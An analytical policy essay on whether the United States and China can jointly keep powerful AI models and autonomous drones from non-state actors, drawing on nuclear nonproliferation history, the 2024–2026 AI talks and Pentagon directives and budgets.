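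Coe and Vaynman call what the superpowers did "collusion" because they reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular countries. Both pressed countries to join and reacted when a country's nuclear activity looked suspicious. Each also refrained from helping or reassuring the countries that the other was trying to stop. Otherwise, a country under American pressure might have turned to Moscow for protection, or one under Soviet pressure to Washington. By acting together, the superpowers shared the burden of enforcement, and neither could exploit the other's restraint.

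The treaty's timing fits the two-power model. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for one in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons, so b was high. Then France and China got the bomb and became much harder for their superpower allies to manage. Letting friends have nuclear weapons began to look like a mistake, and both superpowers became more willing to put resources into enforcement.

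Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to the forum, doubts that nuclear proliferation was so central. He thinks the superpowers had to stabilise their relationship once each could destroy the other, and that the Soviet Union cared above all about keeping the bomb from West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. By then West Germany had joined the treaty, and a nuclear India could help balance China. The United States similarly tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said Washington still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

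If Nuti is right, rivals restrict a weapon together when nothing more urgent divides them, and an agreement may fail just when a crisis makes it most needed. An agreement between the United States and China about AI weapons might therefore not survive a confrontation over Taiwan. But Coe and Vaynman's argument does not require the superpowers to have been consistent. The superpowers' imperfect efforts to restrict the bomb still left far fewer nuclear powers than many people had expected in the 1960s.

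Two countries again control most of the supply, at least of the best AI models, and they would mainly have to regulate their own companies, which is easier than coercing other governments. But many actors could undermine an agreement, because any company with a capable enough model can publish it in an afternoon, while a country needs years and large plants to make a bomb. Julia Macdonald, also writing in the forum, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States on nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union did. Her question applies at least as well to AI.

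### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. The meeting was about military uses of AI, but MacCarthy and Schonander report that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing valued the talks partly as a way to stabilise the relationship, much as it had valued talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

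The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Before then, in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the 2026 dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

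Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and in February 2026 four of its participants published essays on non-state actors. Chan proposed that the two countries adopt common safety guidelines for AI models, so that criminals could not choose whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards. He also wanted the governments to share information about people who had tried to misuse models, including the prompts they used. Qi supported these ideas on the condition that cooperation start small, deal with specific dangers such as attacks on hospitals and banks, and avoid holding back poorer countries' development.

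Three months after these essays, which were opinion pieces, the American government took up the subject. On 14 May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, Bessent announced the protocol to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. He meant AI models, not drones. Lawder, reporting for Reuters, linked the talks to Anthropic's Mythos model, which officials feared criminals or terrorists might use to disrupt the financial system. Five days later a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a broader and vaguer commitment than the one Bessent had announced. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that nothing was signed.

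Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told Reuters that he expected the first meeting of the US-China AI dialogue to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a leading model (quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House's fact sheet has the same two items and that the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", although the Chinese list calls it AI.

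The Chinese list does not mention non-state actors, and Berkowitz does not report the protocol on them among the American items. The incident channel could still help with such actors. If a criminal group used a Chinese model to attack an American bank, the governments could use the channel to work out who was responsible. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other.

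On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how such an understanding would work,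 according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

| Meeting | What one side said | What both sides confirmed | What they put in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Each described its own concerns | That they had met | No substantive agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | A shared affirmation, not a formal agreement |
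| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: a protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI | Nothing signed |
| Washington, September 2026 | White House: both will say "super intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate lists with both items |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans in all military decisions that use AI | That they had discussed AI | China's account: AI under human control |

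So far, the governments have agreed in writing to talk and to warn each other, but not to withhold any model, drone or component from anyone. Even the understanding that Bessent described in November is about how armies use AI, so an army could follow it while its weapons leaked to militias.

### Why this may be the easiest subject to agree on

An agreement on non-state actors doesn't have to limit the weapons that two rival powers might need against each other, as most arms control does. Zheng Lefeng argues in the Brookings-Tsinghua essays that the aim would be to keep terrorists and criminals from the most dangerous abilities without constraining either country's AI development. Neither country would have to worry much about losing ground to the other. In the model, a narrow agreement like this keeps b and c small, so it can be worthwhile even if H is uncertain.

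Both countries would also be targets. Chan notes that each has critical infrastructure to protect, and that together they have the great majority of the best models and the largest computing clusters. They may be the only important suppliers of the most capable models for now.

The two governments have cooperated against criminals before. Xinhua's list from September reports that their police forces had recently worked together on several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects. This is a useful precedent because many of these chemicals, like AI models, have legitimate uses. The governments did not have to ban the chemicals or trust each other about anything else. But investigating the misuse of a leading AI model could reveal military secrets, which drug investigations rarely do.

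MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments should begin by having technical experts from both countries meet regularly to share how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. Each country would adopt whatever measures it found useful, without negotiating them or making them conditional on what the other did. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "parallel" action. MacCarthy and Schonander give the Lima statement as an example of what might result. Each government wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons anyway, so the two only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

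In the two-power model, this approach is enough when a country benefits from its own restrictions regardless of what its rival does, as it probably does when it makes companies stop their chatbots from helping with biological weapons. The approach can also help with an assurance problem, because a government that has seen its rival's tests and safeguards has more reason to believe that the rival will restrict. It would do little to solve a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if the United States and China both profit from selling drones to unreliable governments, they will still profit after sharing information about the danger.

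### Trust and verification

Each government has grounds to suspect that the other wants an agreement for competitive reasons. Bessent told CNBC in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted the countries would be discussing them if China were leading. He also said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements and spread them around the world. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington wanted to preserve its lead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, has proposed agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

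Chinese officials, for their part, worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters (quoted in ThePrint). They have also seen American companies withhold help with defence. Anthropic gave 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos to find and repair flaws in their systems, but none were Chinese, and its chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Giving a rival power its most capable hacking tool would have carried some risk, but a Chinese bank that cannot use the best defensive tool will find it hard to believe that the two countries are on the same side against hackers.

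The wider dispute over technology has continued through the talks. The United States announced new restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) cites analysts who said the curbs would test the two countries' fragile détente. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their arguments over chips and export controls remain unresolved. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips out of the safety talks, and McGuire, who favours tighter controls, agrees. It is harder to predict whether China will continue to keep chips and safety separate.

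The superpowers did not need goodwill to agree on arms control. American and Soviet agreements usually covered only one type of weapon or delivery system but had strong verification, according to a brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. Michael O'Hanlon, the other American contributor to the Brookings-Tsinghua essays, warns that verification will be harder for AI because computers and biological laboratories are not large and distinctive like missile bases and uranium plants. He also points out that governments have never found a good way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

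Some agreements would be easier to verify than others. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, so a ban on publishing dangerous models would be fairly easy to monitor. Each country could also test the safeguards on the other's public chatbots by asking for dangerous help, much as independent researchers already do. It would be much harder to check whether a laboratory protects its unreleased weights from thieves, because an inspector would have to learn how the protection works, which is information a spy would want. A secret transfer of software to a proxy might leave no evidence.

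But a government may detect a violation too late to stop it. When inspectors discover that a country is diverting uranium, other governments may still have months or years to respond before it has a bomb, but by the time a government sees that its rival has allowed the release of a dangerous model, thousands of people may have downloaded it. Monitoring would therefore have to begin before release, which is why an exchange of testing methods could be more valuable than it sounds. It would help even more if each government told the other in advance which models it expected to be dangerous, though neither has published a commitment to do so.

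### Open weights and other suppliers

Open-weight models are the hardest subject for the talks because they give China much influence and help it work around its chip shortage. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to use the talks to press China to restrict these models. They expect China would see this as a disguised attempt to weaken its AI industry, and they note the United States does not restrict its own open models. They suggest the countries instead work together to make open models safer, since nobody yet knows how to stop a user from removing the safeguards on a downloaded model.

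That is sensible advice for keeping the talks alive, but it leaves out the most important restriction, a joint rule that would bar the publication of only the most dangerous models. If one public release is enough to give everyone a weapon, shared guidelines for chatbots will not keep it from a capable criminal. A joint rule like the one Huang Li proposes for China has a better chance because it would keep b small. China's draft export controls suggest that some people in Beijing would consider such a rule for China's own reasons.

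Zheng considers cooperation between the United States and China necessary but far from sufficient, because AI is cheap, easy to copy and already spread throughout the civilian economy. People who want to misuse AI would move to whichever country regulated it least. Zheng therefore wants the two powers to agree on a few red lines first and then bring in other countries through the United Nations. The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but that summer's meetings also exposed disagreements between the two powers, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates.

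Eliza Gheorghe's history of the nuclear market, *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019), suggests that the two powers could influence how many other suppliers there are. She argues that without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder for buyers. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to block this for a long time because they could put pressure on suppliers as well as buyers. The two powers today might do something similar with AI chips, since a company in a third country would need a great many of them to train a leading model. However, China would be reluctant to support chip controls that the United States had designed largely to hold China back.

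Together, the two powers can probably only delay access to weapon-capable models until someone else catches up. The value of that delay depends on how far behind the others are. Suppose again that better defences reduce the yearly harm by a fifth each year. If the next supplier is T years behind, restricting together averts a share 1 − 0.8^T of the total harm. With H = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, this is worth the sacrifice only if T is more than about 1.6 years. A lead of five months, roughly the gap between Zhipu's open model and Mythos Preview, would not be enough. The United States and China may well have a longer lead over everyone else, which is the lead that matters here. But a short lead is a reason to agree soon and to choose restrictions that require little sacrifice.

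Rival powers have much less hope of restricting autonomous drones together. Several countries besides the United States and China already make and export armed drones, and hobbyists can assemble crude ones from parts that no agreement between two governments could keep off the market. A joint rule on factory-made munitions would still reduce harm, because each supplier adds to the number available. But the rule would have to include countries such as Turkey, Israel and Iran, and provide a way to punish governments that sold to militias anyway. The announced results of the 2026 talks between the United States and China do not address the sale of drones to armed groups.

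## Whether military planning has taken the risk seriously

A government can plan against the spread of AI weapons to armed groups without a rival's agreement. If the strongest armed forces have studied the danger carefully and decided to do little, that counts against Tegmark's claim, because they know their own weaknesses better than he does. If they have hardly considered it, their inaction is poor evidence about their interests.

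### Four tests

Armed forces that took the danger seriously would probably do four things:

- identify it in their strategy;
- make an office responsible for preventing it, with a budget;
- take it into account in what they buy, export and give away;
- examine it in exercises or threat assessments.

What military powers buy and export is better evidence of how seriously they take a risk than what they write in strategy documents. The US Marine Corps' plan for a war with China, Force Design 2030, is a useful yardstick. RUSI reports that the Marines gave up $16 billion of proven equipment, including their tanks, to pay for new technology such as long-range anti-ship missiles. They accepted that they might become worse at conventional land war. Whether or not the plan is wise, these sacrifices are clear evidence that the Marines believed their own threat assessment.

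Counter-drone defence is not enough to pass these tests, because a military could spend heavily on it while doing nothing about the spread of the weapons. A jammer protects a base from a militia's drone but doesn't affect how the militia got it. Defence can discourage groups from buying drones if attacks keep failing, but it can also push them towards autonomous drones that jammers can't stop.

Weapons can also spread from a power's own arsenal, through diversion or copying, so a strategy that considers only the enemy's suppliers leaves out part of the problem.

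### The American commission of 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, addressed the problem directly in its final report. The report's weapons chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, separates home-made weapons from factory-made ones. The commission expected regulation to do little about makeshift weapons built from commercial parts, and thought that keeping them from terrorists would take intelligence sharing and police work.

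For more sophisticated weapons, the NSCAI commissioners recommended "proliferation-resistant features", which would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon. They modelled these on the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. NSCAI notes that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and suggests that it might share locks for autonomous weapons with Russia and China. This would serve American interests, because a militia with a stolen Russian munition is as dangerous as one with a stolen American munition. But the commissioners were not sure that anyone could build such a lock for AI without also making the weapon much more effective, in which case sharing it would help a rival.

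The same commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that states had not agreed on a definition, that inspectors would need access to secret code, and that Russia and China would probably break their promises. So they favoured nonproliferation without self-restraint, the combination a purely self-interested military power would most likely choose.

Their proposal was specific about the technology but didn't include a funding amount, deadline or responsible office. They wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to fund research, but had no power to make either department do it.

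### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon could have turned some of this into policy in January 2023, when it rewrote Directive 3000.09. The directive requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons, apart from certain defensive and non-lethal ones, before formal development and again before fielding. For each review, it lists seven things they must verify, such as testing, legality and whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgement. Neither list includes how useful the weapon would be to someone who stole or captured it.

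The directive does require anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity to prevent "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", and its definition of a failure includes enemy hacking and infiltration of the supply chain. These provisions are meant to stop an enemy from making an American weapon attack the wrong target, not to stop someone who takes the weapon and uses it as designed, although anti-tamper mechanisms would presumably make that harder too. Before fielding, officials must also check that the weapon complies with a separate instruction on protecting technology, whose title gives its purpose as maintaining technological advantage.

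The Pentagon must show that it can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly, so that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour. This requirement is sensible for safety, but it could make a captured weapon more useful to a militia, which could reprogram it for new targets. Only a good lock would let the Pentagon reprogram the weapon while keeping a militia from doing so, which makes NSCAI's recommendation more important.

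The directive requires officials to follow existing rules on technology security and disclosure to foreign governments when they approve weapons sales and transfers abroad. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the United States loses exclusive control over the weapons once they leave the country. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic concludes that the directive "does nothing to curb the proliferation of autonomous weapons systems". That is too strong, since existing export rules can block a sale and anti-tamper mechanisms may slow a thief. But the directive adds no export condition specific to autonomy, such as a requirement that the buyer be able to disable a lost weapon. The clinic also noted that the senior review had apparently never been used, so better review questions would not yet have changed any weapon.

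### The strategy for countering drones

In December 2024 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, announced a strategy for countering hostile drones and other unmanned systems. The strategy is classified, but the Department of Defense (2024) published a two-page fact sheet that identifies the danger more clearly than the directive does. According to the fact sheet, cheap and widely available systems have "democratized precision strike" and are changing how armed forces and non-state actors achieve their aims. Attackers may be able to strike American forces without being identified. The department expected the systems to become cheaper, more autonomous and better able to operate in swarms.

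Three of the strategy's five parts are mainly about defence: protecting forces and bases, getting counter-drone equipment to them faster, and redesigning the future force to be less vulnerable. Another is about understanding the threat, which could include the kind of assessment that serious planning requires.

The remaining part is real nonproliferation. The department promised to act against the networks that "drive the development and proliferation of unmanned systems", including through deliberate campaigns with other parts of the government. This could mean targeting a smuggler, a front company or a state sponsor's supply route. But the promise applies only "whenever possible", and the fact sheet names no office responsible for keeping it.

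The strategy is about adversaries' use of drones, so the fact sheet doesn't cover American weapons that thieves might steal, corrupt officers might sell or careless allies might lose. Its only mention of exports is a promise to make the department's counter-drone equipment easier to export to close allies and partners.

### The new command

Hegseth's Pentagon has since concentrated on getting more drones. In July 2026, Hegseth put one official in charge of both offensive and defensive unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to help the armed forces adopt autonomous and robotic weapons faster, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It will have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate military service.

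The officials preparing the command work under the name Project Agincourt. Hegseth chose it because English archers with a new technology, the longbow, defeated a larger French force in heavy armour in 1415, which he compared to cheap drones defeating expensive older weapons. Tegmark starts from almost the same observation but sees the United States as the side in armour, while Hegseth wants it to become the side with longbows. The United States could be both, because buying cheap weapons does not make a military's remaining ships, aircraft and bases less attractive targets for someone else's cheap weapons.

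The project's leaders sent a one-page memo on 30 November. It gives the Autonomous Warfare Command's mission as leading the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It sets deadlines for creating robotics careers, consulting Congress, nominating a commander by 7 January and starting operations by 1 October 2027. The reported mission and deadlines don't include keeping the weapons from anyone.

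A one-page memo can't reasonably be expected to cover every risk, and the command may get such a job later. But people judge a new organisation by its mission statement. Officers who have to deliver large numbers of cheap drones quickly will have little reason to slow down and ask where the drones might end up. *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare* (Chastain, 2026) quotes a statement that cheap computing, AI and commercial manufacturing have "enabled the proliferation of low-cost, high-precision strike". The planners here know about this proliferation, but they treat it as a reason to buy more drones.

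| Document | Theft and capture | Resale | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI chapter, 2021 | Recommends locks against unauthorised users | No specific measure | Warns that algorithms spread easily; recommends protection against reprogramming |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Requires anti-tamper mechanisms, but against interference | Existing export rules apply | No specific measure; refers to a separate instruction on protecting technology |
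| Counter-drone fact sheet, 2024 | Not covered for American weapons | Promises campaigns against supply networks | Not covered |
| Autonomous Warfare Command memo, 2026, as reported | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Money and purchases

Proposed spending reflects the same priorities. MeriTalk reports that a Pentagon budget proposal includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone defence. The counter-drone figure is good evidence that the Pentagon takes hostile drones seriously.

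Prevention costs much less than counter-drone defence, so one shouldn't expect a similar budget for it. The State Department spent less than $50 million over five years on the programme that destroyed tens of thousands of shoulder-fired missiles. That is under $10 million a year, or less than a two-thousandth of the proposed counter-drone budget. A small office with the authority to delay a sale or change a design would be a better sign of serious planning, but neither the directive nor the fact sheet creates one for autonomous weapons.

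The loosening of drone export rules between 2020 and 2025 suggests that concern about proliferation has not influenced exports much either, although those changes mainly applied to large aircraft.

Military procurement also determines what an enemy can capture. In early 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from military contracts after the company refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI then agreed to supply its own models, but only through the cloud. Hiebert reports that OpenAI's national security chief said this would keep the models out of weapons, since an autonomous system has to run its software on board. It also prevents a militia from extracting a model from a captured drone. But start-ups are now trying to build AI that runs on board, and someone might recover a copy of the model from any weapon that carries it into battle.

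The United States is also deploying these systems against criminal groups. MeriTalk reports that Southern Command, which covers Latin America, has set up its own autonomous warfare command to work with regional allies against cartel networks. The new command might help break up the networks that supply cartels with drones. But it would also bring advanced drones within reach of organisations that are good at bribery and theft, so it would be a sensible place to start using locks.

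### Britain and China

British policy has concentrated on human control. In an annex to its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the British government called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of autonomous weapons, but RUSI complains that it didn't specify what was appropriate. At the UN talks in 2023, Britain was among the countries that wanted to examine the weapons' common characteristics and effects. Both positions are about how states should use them. RUSI's researchers reviewed British and NATO policy documents and concluded that the wider debate focused on ethics, legal definitions and the most expensive systems. They wanted more attention to the simpler weapons that are likely to spread first.

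Outsiders know much less about China's planning. NSCAI wrote in 2021 that neither China nor Russia had published anything equivalent to Directive 3000.09, and that their procedures for approving autonomous weapons were secret, "if they exist at all". The commissioners were arguing that America was more responsible than its competitors, so they had a reason to stress the contrast. But without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese officials consider what would happen if an armed group captured a weapon.

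China's purchases are easier to study. Researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese armed forces had issued since 2022. According to Hiebert, they found prototypes for piloting unmanned combat vehicles, tracking ships, responding to cyberattacks and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. Xi has purged more than half of the army's top officers in a corruption crackdown, and the researchers suggest that China may want these systems partly because its leaders distrust their officers. That distrust would also be a good reason to worry about officers selling weapons, but there is no public sign that it has affected how China guards them.

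NSCAI criticised China for selling armed drones with autonomous functions, including one made by Ziyan, but Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 are partly meant to stop the spread of some AI technologies. China may therefore be paying more attention to the spread of AI models than of drones. The American government shows a similar difference, since it acted quickly to restrict Anthropic's Mythos models. But in both countries the known decisions about models came from the civilian government, so they are only indirect evidence of what military planners think.

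### Two calls for more attention

In October 2018 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains officials and diplomats, published Philip Chertoff's *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*. The paper argues that countries had debated autonomous weapons almost entirely as something states would use. Chertoff wrote that the international community "has been painfully slow" to address the acquisition of these weapons by non-state actors, and he recommended export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

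Chertoff gives two reasons why armed groups want advanced weapons. Such weapons let them use more force against stronger enemies, and owning a weapon that only a few powerful countries have brings prestige. RUSI's idea of an adoption advantage leaves out prestige, which might lead a group to acquire a few autonomous drones even if they add little to its military strength. But prestige fades as a weapon becomes common, so it is a better reason to expect early adoption than mass adoption.

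Later work has addressed part of Chertoff's complaint. NSCAI discussed non-state actors three years later and went further than he did on technical measures, and the ICRC raised the danger in its 2026 working paper for the UN experts. But the negotiations that followed the November conference are still mainly about how states use autonomous weapons. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, The National Interest argued that the United States still needed to think through a policy on stopping the spread of autonomous weapons. This suggests that neither Chertoff's paper nor NSCAI's report had led to one by then.

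In 2024, RUSI argued that armed forces had "the opportunity, and arguably the responsibility" to lead the conversation about proliferation and shape the outcome. This was an unusual request, since governments normally leave arms control to diplomats. RUSI appealed to the armed forces because they decide what manufacturers have to build and how their own people choose targets. An army that refuses to buy a munition without a lock can change the whole market more quickly than a treaty.

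RUSI also recommended stronger criminal laws, export controls, defences such as electronic warfare, and more sharing of information between the armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. It wanted the export controls to cover semi-autonomous weapons that a buyer could upgrade to full autonomy. Otherwise, a government could approve the sale of a weapon that needed only one software change to become autonomous.

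The Pentagon has since done much of what RUSI recommended for defence, though there is no reason to think RUSI prompted it. Its counter-drone strategy also promised closer work with other departments and support for responsible norms. It has done much less to lead efforts against proliferation. In the most visible debates since then, the United States has loosened drone export rules, refused in Spain to sign the declaration on military AI, and proposed optional guidelines in Geneva. None of those decisions was mainly about armed groups, which suggests that armed groups have not been a priority.

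### How planners could defend themselves

Planners could reply that defence is the better investment because the weapons will spread whatever they do. RUSI also calls the spread of autonomous weapons inevitable, and thinks regulating access to home-made ones is probably impossible. An interceptor works against any drone within its reach, including the hobbyist-built as well as the factory-made, while an export rule works against only some.

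For home-made drones, this is mostly right. For factory-made munitions, it depends on the numbers. Suppose that a lock adds *k* to the price of each munition and that a share *s* of the munitions would otherwise reach armed groups. If the lock always works, the cost of keeping one weapon from them is

k ÷ s.

In a hypothetical example, a lock costs $400 per munition and one munition in a hundred would otherwise leak to armed groups, so the army pays $40,000 for each weapon it keeps from them. That is much less than the $250,000 it costs to fire two Coyote interceptors at a drone. But two Ukrainian interceptors cost only $2,000, so an army with enough of them in the right place should prefer them to the lock. If only one munition in a thousand would leak, the lock costs $400,000 per weapon kept from armed groups, which is more than either pair of interceptors. However, most places have no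 interceptors, and the lock protects those places too.

Planners can't make this comparison without estimating how many of their own weapons will leak, and neither the directive nor the fact sheet contains such an estimate. RUSI calls proliferation inevitable but still recommends both defence and export controls, so inevitability does not by itself justify choosing only one.

The Pentagon may well have studied the capture and copying of its weapons in detail and kept the work secret, but that possibility is harder to assess. The Department of Defense confirms that the full counter-drone strategy is classified, and a government would have good reasons not to reveal which of its weapons a terrorist could most easily use.

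The less likely a serious military would be to publish its planning, the less one can infer from public silence. Suppose the initial chance that a military takes the risk seriously is 50 per cent. A serious military would probably have to publish its export conditions, because manufacturers and customers need to know them. If 80 per cent of serious militaries and 10 per cent of the others would publish such conditions, finding none lowers the chance to about 18 per cent. If only 15 per cent of serious militaries and 5 per cent of the others would reveal an exercise on the subject, finding none lowers the chance from 50 per cent to only about 47 per cent.

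These figures are invented, but they show why the four tests can't be given equal weight. Public documents are fairly good evidence about declared strategy, export policy and the missions of new commands, but poor evidence about exercises, intelligence assessments and the design of particular weapons. Even a good classified study would not prove that anyone acted on it. Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, the weapons executive Palmer Luckey and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Musk signed the 2015 open letter, so he knows the argument about proliferation. But the project's stated purpose is American military dominance, and its studies may never become public.

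Planners' strongest defence is that falling behind a rival is more dangerous than anything an armed group could do with drones. Losing a war to China would harm the United States far more than a militia's attacks would, and NSCAI argued that success in battle may come to depend on the performance of AI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to work on "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to its use of AI, according to Hiebert. Adding a review of what would happen if a weapon were stolen would create another such barrier.

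But locks, inventories and export conditions would leave the Pentagon free to use its own weapons, and rivalry can even encourage such measures. The Pentagon already protects advanced technology so that China can't copy it, and those protections would probably hinder a militia too.

That protection, however, is likely to be weakest against armed groups. The Pentagon has the most reason to protect technology that a rival lacks, but China can already make cheap drones. A munition that an army expects to lose by the thousand may not seem worth an expensive lock or the individual inspection that each exported Stinger received after 2003. Yet it is the kind of weapon a militia could use most easily, and the new command's job is to produce it in large numbers.
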